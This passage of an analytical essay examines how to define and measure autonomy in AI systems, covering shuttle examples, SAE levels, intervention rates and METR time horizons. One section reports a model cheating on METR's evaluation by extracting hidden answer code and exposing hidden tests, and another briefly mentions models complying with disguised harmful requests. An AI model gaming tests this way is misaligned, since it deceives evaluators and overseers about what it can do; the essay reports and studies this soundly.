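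Ritz and colleagues endorse an earlier finding that testing must adapt as the system under test changes. For example, if the night detector starts to classify reflections as people, the company needs new tests with wet roads and shop windows. A person or another program has to identify when the old tests no longer cover the relevant failures.

The assurance case can also change while the system runs. The method in the first section's cone detector example does this by updating the confidence in a safety argument. On the shuttle, a growing number of disagreements between camera and scanner could lower the confidence in the claim about darkness, and the company could stop night service if that confidence fell too far. *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* calls for a history of adaptation decisions to help the system make better ones. That history would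 also show an investigator what the system had changed before an accident.

Updating the confidence in an argument doesn't repair the argument itself. If the detector learns to ignore people who stand still, and the case doesn't cover that hazard, the confidence figure may stay high. People still have to revise the claims from time to time.

### Learning in operation in aviation

European aviation guidance mostly avoids these difficulties by focusing on models that finish learning before use. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *Christmas Challenge*, a blog post by 120magl, reports that the specifications exclude online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This summary is weak evidence for the exact wording, and the final rules may differ.

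ED-324, the industry standard under development for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning, starts from a similar position. It focuses at first on offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is due in June 2027.

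The draft guidance EASA released in June 2026 includes reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Engineers can do this training in a simulator, then freeze the controller and test the frozen version, so including the method doesn't amount to accepting aircraft that learn in flight. An aircraft that kept learning this way with passengers on board would raise all the problems of the nightly detector.

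For models already in service, EASA asks how people will detect and manage drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour. It also expects configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. An operator whose frozen model drifts will therefore need people to train, test and install a new one.

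## What frameworks mean by autonomy

Autonomy is a separate property from adaptability, because a controller that no longer learns can still steer an aircraft without human input. The European Commission treats the two as distinct but closely related in its guidelines on the AI Act. Frameworks use the word "autonomy" in at least four ways. It can mean making decisions free from human control, having some independence from people, achieving an assigned goal without help, or being able to change the goal itself. An assessor can learn very little from a claim that a system is autonomous without knowing which meaning is intended.

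### Deciding free from human control

The University of York defines autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control", and "automatic" as able to operate independently of human control. The difference is in what it means by decisions. It means those that people might otherwise have made and that need intelligence and an understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or recognising that an object is a person and not a lamp-post. Choosing between branches, which every program does, is not enough. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic but not autonomous.

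The university accepts that this line isn't sharp, and gives three signs that "autonomous" is the better word:

- The environment is open, like a public road, instead of closed and well understood.
- The system has a very large range of options, perhaps an unlimited one.
- There is considerable uncertainty about the situation or about what to do.

In their guidance on autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues use nearly the same definition but write "free from direct human control". Adding "direct" makes it clearer that a system can count as autonomous while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. They also describe particular capabilities as autonomous, and these are often only part of what a system does. The office robot in their example delivers packages autonomously but relies on a person to load them.

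Dstl adds that the system must use AI to determine its own course of action. Unlike a highly automated system, an autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Dstl says this ability makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, makes a similar distinction. Fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, so bidt reserves "autonomous" for systems with tasks too complex for anyone to program every situation in advance.

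One difficulty with this approach is that it makes autonomy depend on how engineers built the system. If two shuttles behaved identically on every trip, but one followed hand-written rules and the other a learned model, only the second would be autonomous under Dstl's definition. The distinction matters much less to a pedestrian than to an assessor, who needs different evidence for each shuttle.

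### Some independence from people

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 explains this as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's guidelines, only systems designed to work solely under full manual control fail this condition. A system can meet it even if a person has to enter every input, as long as it produces an output that the person didn't control by hand or specify exactly.

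A pocket calculator seems to pass this test, because somebody who types 17 × 23 hasn't specified the output, 391. The Act doesn't have to cover calculators, though, because an AI system must also be able to infer how to generate its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. The autonomy condition therefore excludes very little by itself. At one point the Commission asks for a "reasonable" degree of independence, but it doesn't explain how much that is.

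A low bar makes sense in a law that applies only to systems that clear it. If the bar were high, a company could escape the Act by adding a button for an employee to press. The Commission expects the level of autonomy to matter again when a provider decides what human oversight a system needs. But meeting the Act's condition is not evidence that a system can safely run without supervision.

### Achieving an assigned goal

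Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the US standards agency NIST, defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals (quoted by bidt). Human operators or another system can assign these goals. If a scheduling program sends the shuttle to the station, the shuttle is as autonomous in getting there as if a person had sent it.

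This meaning of autonomy is probably the most practical for assurance, because an assessor can check whether the system achieved the goal and whether anyone helped. Counting the help is harder than it seems, though.

Definitions of autonomy can also easily mix this meaning with a standard of quality. The EU's machinery regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions are ensured without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of these functions was no longer guaranteed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. A warehouse cart with worn brakes might still take every pallet to the right bay without help, and calling it "not autonomous" would hide the problem with its brakes. An assurance case is clearer if it makes separate claims about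 what the cart does alone and how safely it does it.

### Changing the goal

The most demanding definition comes from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). According to bidt, which quotes the definition, an autonomous system can change its own goal or "intended domain of use" without outside intervention, control or supervision. bidt points out that this contradicts several other definitions, in which people set the goals in advance. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a shuttle would not be autonomous just because it always drove perfectly to the station, but it might be if it could decide to deliver parcels instead.

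The definition doesn't settle what counts as a goal. Suppose someone asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent decides to reproduce the bug, then write a test, then replace an old library, and it drops one of these aims when it proves unnecessary. If these smaller aims count as goals, the agent changes its goals constantly, and so does any route planner that picks a new turning. If only the original instruction counts, hardly any product on sale is autonomous. The second reading seems closer to the definition's purpose.

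"Intended domain of use" is awkward too, because people decide what is intended. If the company bans the shuttle from heavy rain and it drives through a downpour, it has left its intended domain without modifying it. If leaving the domain counted as modifying it, any shuttle with a broken rain sensor would count as autonomous. A system that could redefine its own domain would be extremely hard to assure, because every claim about it depends on stated conditions, which the system could change.

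ISO/IEC's usage is fairly consistent. Its standard defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that takes actions to achieve its goals, and an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". A typical coding agent is therefore automated in this vocabulary, even though its seller probably calls it autonomous. The definition of autonomy seems likely to stay the same for now. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms such as "large language model" and "prompt" but doesn't change that definition. The catalogue entry for a second project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, registered in October 2025, doesn't include the planned changes.

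### Four systems and four meanings

The table applies the four meanings to a thermostat, a spam filter, the shuttle and the coding agent.

| System | Decides free from human control | Some independence from people | Achieves an assigned goal | Can change its own goal or domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Only loosely | No |
| Spam filter | Depends on its authority | Yes | Only loosely | No |
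| Shuttle | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the operator steps in | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, where it needn't ask | Yes | Yes, for some tasks | Depends on what counts as a goal |

The thermostat is automatic for the same reason as the kettle. It keeps a room at 20 degrees without help, but it does none of the planning that ALFUS includes in autonomy. Some frameworks treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In LENS, the evaluation framework described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, autonomy ranges from simple tasks such as reacting to a sensor reading up to self-sufficiency in a complex environment. The thermostat would be at the bottom of that range.

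It is less clear whether a spam filter is autonomous. Its environment is open because spammers keep changing their methods, it often can't be certain about a message, and it does sorting that a person would otherwise have to do. But it has only two options. The University of York explains that an autonomous system has both the capability and the authority to decide. A filter has that authority if it moves messages to the junk folder, but not if it only adds a warning label. This difference doesn't matter under the Act, because the Commission uses spam detection as an example of an AI system.

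### What levels of autonomy rank

Many frameworks rate autonomy in levels instead of classing a system as autonomous or not. The best-known levels are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which describes how the human and the system divide the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Limited domain |
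|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person, usually on request | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

The driving tasks in SAE International's levels of automation don't include choosing whether, when and where to go, so even a Level 5 car doesn't have to choose its own destination. SAE advises against the term "autonomous". It also discourages "control", because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. That is a problem for the University of York's definition of autonomy, which depends on the phrase "human control".

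The shuttle's level depends on what its remote operator has to do. If she must watch the road through the cameras for the whole trip, it is at Level 2. If she can look away but must take over when the shuttle asks, it is at Level 3. If the shuttle can always bring itself to a safe stop without her, it is at Level 4, even if the company excludes heavy rain from its operating conditions. Changing the operator's instructions can't by itself raise the shuttle from Level 3 to Level 4, because the shuttle must be able to stop safely without her.

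SAE International warns against treating a higher level as a greater achievement. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The level doesn't show how difficult the domain is, so an accurate description has to give both the level and the domain.

The levels also leave out some systems. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment. A car whose only automation was SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, would be at Level 0. Yet SMIRK classifies an object as a person and brakes without the driver's approval, which looks very much like a decision free from human control.

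Other fields rank different things. EASA's levels for aviation rank how people and machines share tasks and authority, from AI that assists a person, through teamwork between people and AI, to advanced automation. Software that suggests a diversion airport therefore ranks below software that may choose one. An aviation vocabulary from BSI (2024) defines autonomy itself by a scale of human oversight and control. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*, which builds on SAE's levels, ranks technologies from manual to machine-only. It places a script with a fully known result at the manual end, even if it runs for hours without anybody touching it.

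Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If a coding agent works alone but asks before it deletes anything, its user is an approver. This ranking suits software agents better than a scheme based on driving, because the question of who watches the road has no clear counterpart when an agent edits a thousand files.

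Level numbers from different schemes aren't comparable. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while Level 3 is the most automated level in EASA's scheme.

### Ability, permission and practice

Much of the confusion about autonomy comes from using one word for what a system can do alone, what people allow it to do alone, and what it does alone in practice. Suppose the shuttle can drive itself along its route in daylight, darkness and heavy rain, leaving aside how many pedestrians it misses. The company doesn't let it drive itself in heavy rain, and the remote operator doesn't trust it at night, so she drives it herself whenever it is dark. The shuttle can therefore handle 100% of pedestrian encounters alone, but it is allowed to handle 95% and in practice handles 80%.

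All three figures describe the same shuttle with the same detector, but different people would have to act to change them. The company could raise the 95% by lifting its ban on driving in the rain. To raise the 80%, it would have to persuade the operator. A supplier that improved the detector might not change any of the three figures.

A system can also operate with more autonomy than its permissions allow. Suppose the company requires the operator to confirm that the road is clear before each departure, but she wedges down the confirm button with a folded card. The shuttle now sets off every time without a human check, although nobody authorised it to.

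SAE International bases its levels of driving automation on the role each party is expected to play, so a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. The manufacturer assigns the level from its design intent, and no complete set of tests can verify it. This approach is reasonable for a classification, because a car's level shouldn't change whenever its driver falls asleep. But an assessor who takes "Level 3" to describe what happens in practice will assume that somebody is ready to take over when there may be nobody.

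Levels don't clearly separate ability from permission either. SAE International would still count a car as Level 5 if it could drive on every road in the United States but was legally barred from crossing into Canada. Yet SAE also notes that a manufacturer may limit a system's domain for business reasons. A buyer can't tell from the label whether a Level 4 shuttle avoids rain because it can't handle rain or because the insurance would cost too much.

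Definitions of autonomy differ on whether a system needs authority as well as capability. ALFUS and ISO/IEC 22989 refer to what a system is able to do. The University of York defines autonomy by capability alone but adds authority in its explanation. An agent that could release software but must wait for approval is therefore autonomous under York's definition but arguably not under its explanation.

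### Whether autonomy is a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can treat an agent's level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and the environment it works in. There is a good case for this. A company could build two coding products on the same language model, one in which an engineer approves every edit and another in which the agent edits, tests and releases the code by itself. The products would differ greatly in autonomy even though the model is the same. The airport shuttles also support separating autonomy from capability, since they reached Level 4 without a sophisticated model by operating in a simple domain.

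One objection is that a designer can withhold autonomy but can't create the ability to use it well. If the shuttle can't recognise heavy rain, it can't reliably stop itself when the rain starts, whatever level of autonomy the company assigns. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because they treat capability as separate from autonomy. On their view, the model's capability limits how much autonomy it would be sensible to grant, and the designer chooses a level within that limit. But then the argument is about what the system is permitted to do. If autonomy means the ability to achieve a goal, as it does in ALFUS, the quality of the model is a large part of it.

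A more practical objection is that users don't always play the role the designer gave them. Suppose an engineer receives 200 approval requests a day and spends five seconds on each, which adds up to less than 17 minutes of checking the agent's work. In practice she is close to an observer, even though the design makes her an approver. The designer can have the agent ask for approval only when an edit is risky, so that she has time to read each request. That would probably help, but the company would have to watch how she uses the product to find out.

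The argument is weakest where the limit on an agent depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent's account lacks permission to release software, and the agent cannot change its own permissions, an assessor can check this in the access settings without knowing much about the model. If the only barrier is an instruction to ask first, the limit holds only as long as the model follows it. The designer has still made a decision, but the evidence that it works has to come from tests of the model.

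## Measuring how much a system achieves without intervention

Access settings show what an agent is allowed to do alone, but not how much it achieves that way. To measure that, an assessor must specify the goal, the conditions, what counts as an intervention, what counts as success, and the measurement period. Each of these choices can change the result greatly, even if the system behaves the same. Here, an intervention is an act by a person that changes or replaces what the system is doing during a task.

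### A month of shuttle trips

Suppose the shuttle makes 1,000 daylight trips to the station in a month. On 40 of them the remote operator takes over the driving. On another 110 the shuttle stops behind a parked van, sends her a request to go round it, and drives on to the station by itself once she answers. The shuttle gets no help on the other 850, but it turns back early on 10 of those and arrives more than ten minutes late on 60. The operator drives another 250 trips herself, in darkness or heavy rain.

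| What counts as a trip the shuttle achieved alone | Share of trips |
|---|---|
| It reaches the station and nobody takes over | 95% |
| The operator answers no questions either | 84% |
| It also arrives no more than ten minutes late | 78% |
| The same, with the 250 trips in darkness or rain added to the total | 62% |

The operator's answers change what the shuttle does, so they are interventions in the sense above. A company that counted only takeovers could improve its figure by making the shuttle send the operator more questions, even though the operator would be just as busy.

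The goal affects the result just as much. If the shuttle has to take people to the station and bring them home, and the two journeys fail independently, 78% each way becomes about 61% for the round trip. The measurement period determines which help is counted. If a technician has to restart the shuttle's computer every morning, a count from departure to arrival omits this help, even though the shuttle couldn't run without it.

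### Intervention rates in automated driving

Companies that test automated cars often report interventions per distance driven. The disengagement rate is how often the automated driving switches off. The two can differ because a car may switch off its own automation and brake to a halt without anyone intervening, or an operator may intervene by answering the car's question while the automation stays on.

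Under rules that California introduced in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year the disengagements that followed a detected failure or that the test driver had to make for safety. The count therefore depended partly on a company's judgement of what safety required. In 2025 the state proposed replacing these reports with reports of particular system failures. A US federal order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, instead covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

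Even an honest rate can mislead. Take two invented shuttle fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 10,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Interventions | 10 | 10 |
| Interventions that were needed | 2 | 10 |
| Occasions when help was needed but nobody intervened | 0 | 5 |
| Interventions per 1,000 km | 1 | 1 |
| **Occasions when the shuttles needed help** | **2** | **15** |

Both fleets would report one intervention per 1,000 km, but fleet B needed help more than seven times as often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two fleets were equally likely to need help, fleet A would account for two or fewer of the 17 occasions in only about one in 850 such comparisons.

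The operators' habits explain why the raw rates match. Those in fleet A are nervous and mostly intervene when they don't need to, while those in fleet B miss a third of the occasions when they should. If fleet B's manager told them to intervene less, and they then missed ten occasions instead of five, the reported rate would halve. The shuttles would still need help as often as before, and more people would be in danger.

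Working out the last row takes more effort than counting takeovers. To judge whether an intervention was needed, engineers can replay the recording in a simulator and see what the shuttle would have done if left alone. The answer depends on the simulator's assumptions about other road users, such as whether the cyclist would have swerved. Missed occasions are harder to find, because they could be anywhere in the recordings. If reviewers watch a random tenth of fleet B's driving, they have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

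### Being able to intervene at all

A simple count of interventions gives a perfect score to a system that nobody can interrupt, such as one whose operator has lost the connection. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, covers the ability to interrupt separately, using two properties. User controllability is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in a system's functioning in good time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. On the shuttle, an emergency button for passengers would come under user controllability, and the remote operator's brake under intervenability.

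Intervenability, as ISO/IEC describes it, requires that the operator can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. Both take time. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres a second. If the video reaches the operator half a second late and she needs two seconds to react, the shuttle travels 14 metres before the brakes come on and about five more before it stops, assuming fairly firm braking. It would therefore stop just short of a child who steps out 20 metres ahead. With another second of video delay, it would not stop in time, even with a working brake.

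ISO/IEC says that the extent of intervenability can depend on the scenario, which suggests measuring it with drills. The company could stage hazards on a closed road, in good and bad network conditions, and record how often the operator brings the shuttle to a safe stop in time. An intervention rate means little without this success rate. This also applies to a coding agent with a stop button, if the agent can delete a database before its user clicks.

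Under ISO/IEC's explanation of user controllability, either a human or "another external agent" can intervene. A separate program that stops the shuttle when the laser scanner detects an obstacle would make the shuttle more controllable without adding any human interventions. An assessor measuring how much people have to do can leave out that program's stops, but one measuring how reliable the detector is should count them.

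### METR's time horizon

Self-driving car companies count how often a human intervenes while the task stays much the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead allows no human help and varies the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

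METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
2. It combines the model with software that lets it use tools, then runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.
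3. Programs score the results automatically, and people review runs that may have exploited a flaw in the task.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success double each time the task gets half as long. It succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a person two hours, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less. An assurer who needs high reliability would therefore learn little from the two-hour figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

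A system that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's example. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could tell in advance which group a job belonged to, it could use the model far more safely than its average success rate suggests.

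The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and is commonly misread as how long a model can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Its human times are also fairly long, because the professionals start each task with little background, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

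The choice of tasks also affects the result. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times.

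Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain because a model that solves most of the hardest tasks leaves few failures to use in fitting the curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

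In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the people whose times set the human baseline are a small and unrepresentative sample, and that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself has listed. For instance, the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. These are strong reasons not to treat a time horizon as a measure of autonomy in a job, but weaker reasons to ignore a comparison between two models on the same tasks.

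### Three scores for one model

The definition of success can matter more than anything else in the method. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its interim submissions included code that revealed what the hidden tests contained.

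| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest score is more than 23 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

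If the claim is that an agent does its assigned work without help, it seems right to count cheating as failure. A shop owner who asks for a bug to be fixed hasn't got what he wanted if the agent has only found a way to make the tests pass. Someone studying what the model could do against its owners' wishes might reasonably also look at the higher figures, which count cheating as success, since finding hidden code takes skill. But METR thinks the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the failure rate depends partly on how the test is written.

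The evaluation was external but not fully independent. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post because METR had seen confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, so it is safer to rely on the upward trend than on the exact figures.

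The new suite also has tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of a week on tasks that a program can mark may still fail at much shorter work that only a person can mark.

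### Agents at work

Records from real use avoid artificial tasks, but the company that keeps them usually chooses what to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives self-reported estimates of how often the company's agents complete research assignments without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

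Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write software that runs finished models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

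That effect could be large. Suppose researchers give the agents one monitoring job for every four jobs writing software for finished models. At the reported rates, the agents complete about 36% of all the jobs alone. If the researchers change to three monitoring jobs for every two software jobs, the figure rises to about 57%, although the agents are no better at either kind of job. As with the shuttle's operational profile, the result depends on the mix of work, but here users can change the mix whenever they learn what the system is good at.

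Some human help also comes after the agent has stopped. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that people must do substantial work to correct. A count of interventions that ends when the agent signals that it is done would exclude that work.

In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had met this goal according to its own metrics. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the November rates measure what agents finish alone, while a system that works under direction can get help along the way.

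In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Naam compares such company data with the benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

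Part of the gap arises because METR's human times describe people new to a project. Naam mentions an estimate that experts in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even if they were ten times faster, the benchmark-based figures would still be three or four times too long. Those figures are projected from a general capability score rather than from measured horizons for the models in question, so the remaining gap could reflect projection error as well as the messiness of real work.

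In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that ran the test. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them top its own index of AI capabilities. Success meant producing work that an employer would accept, which is a higher bar than passing an automatic test.

### Interruptions and code

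A system given more autonomy can also be interrupted more often. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, analysed its own records of Claude Code, a coding agent. Newer users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between one message from the user and the next. Experienced users interrupted about 9%, yet they were also about twice as likely to let the agent act without step-by-step approval. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. When an engineer steps in early, there is also no record of whether the agent would have recovered, as with fleet A's nervous operators.

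A system can also make a large difference with little autonomy. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusion.

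In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) score the code that connects a language model to its tools and users, rather than running the agent and counting interventions. The scores cover the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. For example, an inspector could check whether the code lets the agent send emails and whether it has to wait for approval first. This is cheaper and safer than running an untested agent, and outsiders can repeat it if they have the code.

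An assessor can't tell from the code whether the user reads each request before approving it. The assessor needs the logs, preferably from a trial in which a few requests contain deliberate mistakes, to see how many the user catches.

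## Competence as what a system is able to do

Intervention rates, time horizons and approval logs record what happened on particular occasions. A company that wants to open a new shuttle route needs to know what the shuttle will be able to do there before it has any records from that route. Cognitive scientists call what a system does under observation its "performance" and what it is able to do its "competence". A system can fail at a task it is able to do or appear to succeed at one it is not able to do.

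### Able but failing

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance to explain mistakes in speech. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and describes competence as a system's underlying knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run short of memory but still knows the grammar. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

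Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones. They probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well. The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was probably not the obstacle.

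Machines and people face different obstacles when they are tested. An image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually answer freely. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, but the classifier may receive an image that is equally sharp everywhere. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) repeats his warning that differences in how testers present a task can hide what people or machines are able to do.

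The human score in such a comparison also measures only performance. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how well people solved a set of visual puzzles, and cautions that their average score describes paid internet workers at a particular rate of pay. A bonus for correct answers or a tighter time limit might have changed that score. Whether any human can solve a puzzle at all is a separate question about competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related bias, in which critics judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

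### From a result to an ability

Suppose a supplier stages 200 pedestrian encounters on a dark test track, and its detector finds 198 of the people. The supplier concludes that the detector is able to find pedestrians in darkness. This follows only with some further premises:

1. The test measures what the buyer means by finding pedestrians.
2. The result wasn't luck.
3. The detector succeeded by detecting people, not by doing something else that happened to give the same answers.
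4. The track is enough like the streets where the buyer will use the detector.

More testing can rule out luck but may not rule out a shortcut. If all the actors wore reflective vests, the detector may have learned to detect bright stripes. Another 200 successful encounters with the same vests would not show that it can detect someone in an ordinary coat.

Shortcuts like this have misled researchers before. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter post, describes a system that identified skin cancers from photographs partly by whether the picture included a ruler, which was less likely when the tumour was harmless. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin 2024) discusses BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on a few rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion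 that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "the dog chased the boy" implies "the boy chased the dog". When researchers wrote examples that the rules got wrong, the model did worse.

A test score is also poor evidence of competence when the system has memorised the answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised one standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its score on them did little to show that it could reason about causes.

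To infer inability from failure, we must also assume that the test gave the system a fair chance and that the system would not have succeeded under other suitable conditions. These assumptions often fail for language models, because their results depend heavily on how testers prompt them. Showing a model a few worked examples, or asking it to reason step by step, can raise its score without changing the model. Harding and Sharadin also mention that GPT-4 seemed to have got worse at coding after an update because the scoring method could not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

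A single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failure as an observation, not a diagnosis, since the cause might be ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer. A refusal is also weak evidence, because some models refuse a harmful request in its ordinary form but comply when a user disguises it, which shows they had the ability.

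Assessors can credit a system with an ability it lacks or overlook one it has. The first mistake is more dangerous when the ability is detecting pedestrians, and the second when it is something like designing a toxic molecule.

### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin start from a simple definition that they think most practitioners use: a model is able to do something if there are some conditions in which it does so reliably. This allows for bad prompts, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. It also excludes a program that outputs random words, which could produce any correct answer once but none reliably. However, by this definition, the vest detector can also find pedestrians if the pedestrians in the tests always wear vests.

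They therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't assume that a model has a will. An output counts as an attempt at addition if the aim of adding numbers explains it better than any other aim does. Testers can check this by changing the input in two ways:

- If they make a change that matters to the task, the output should change.
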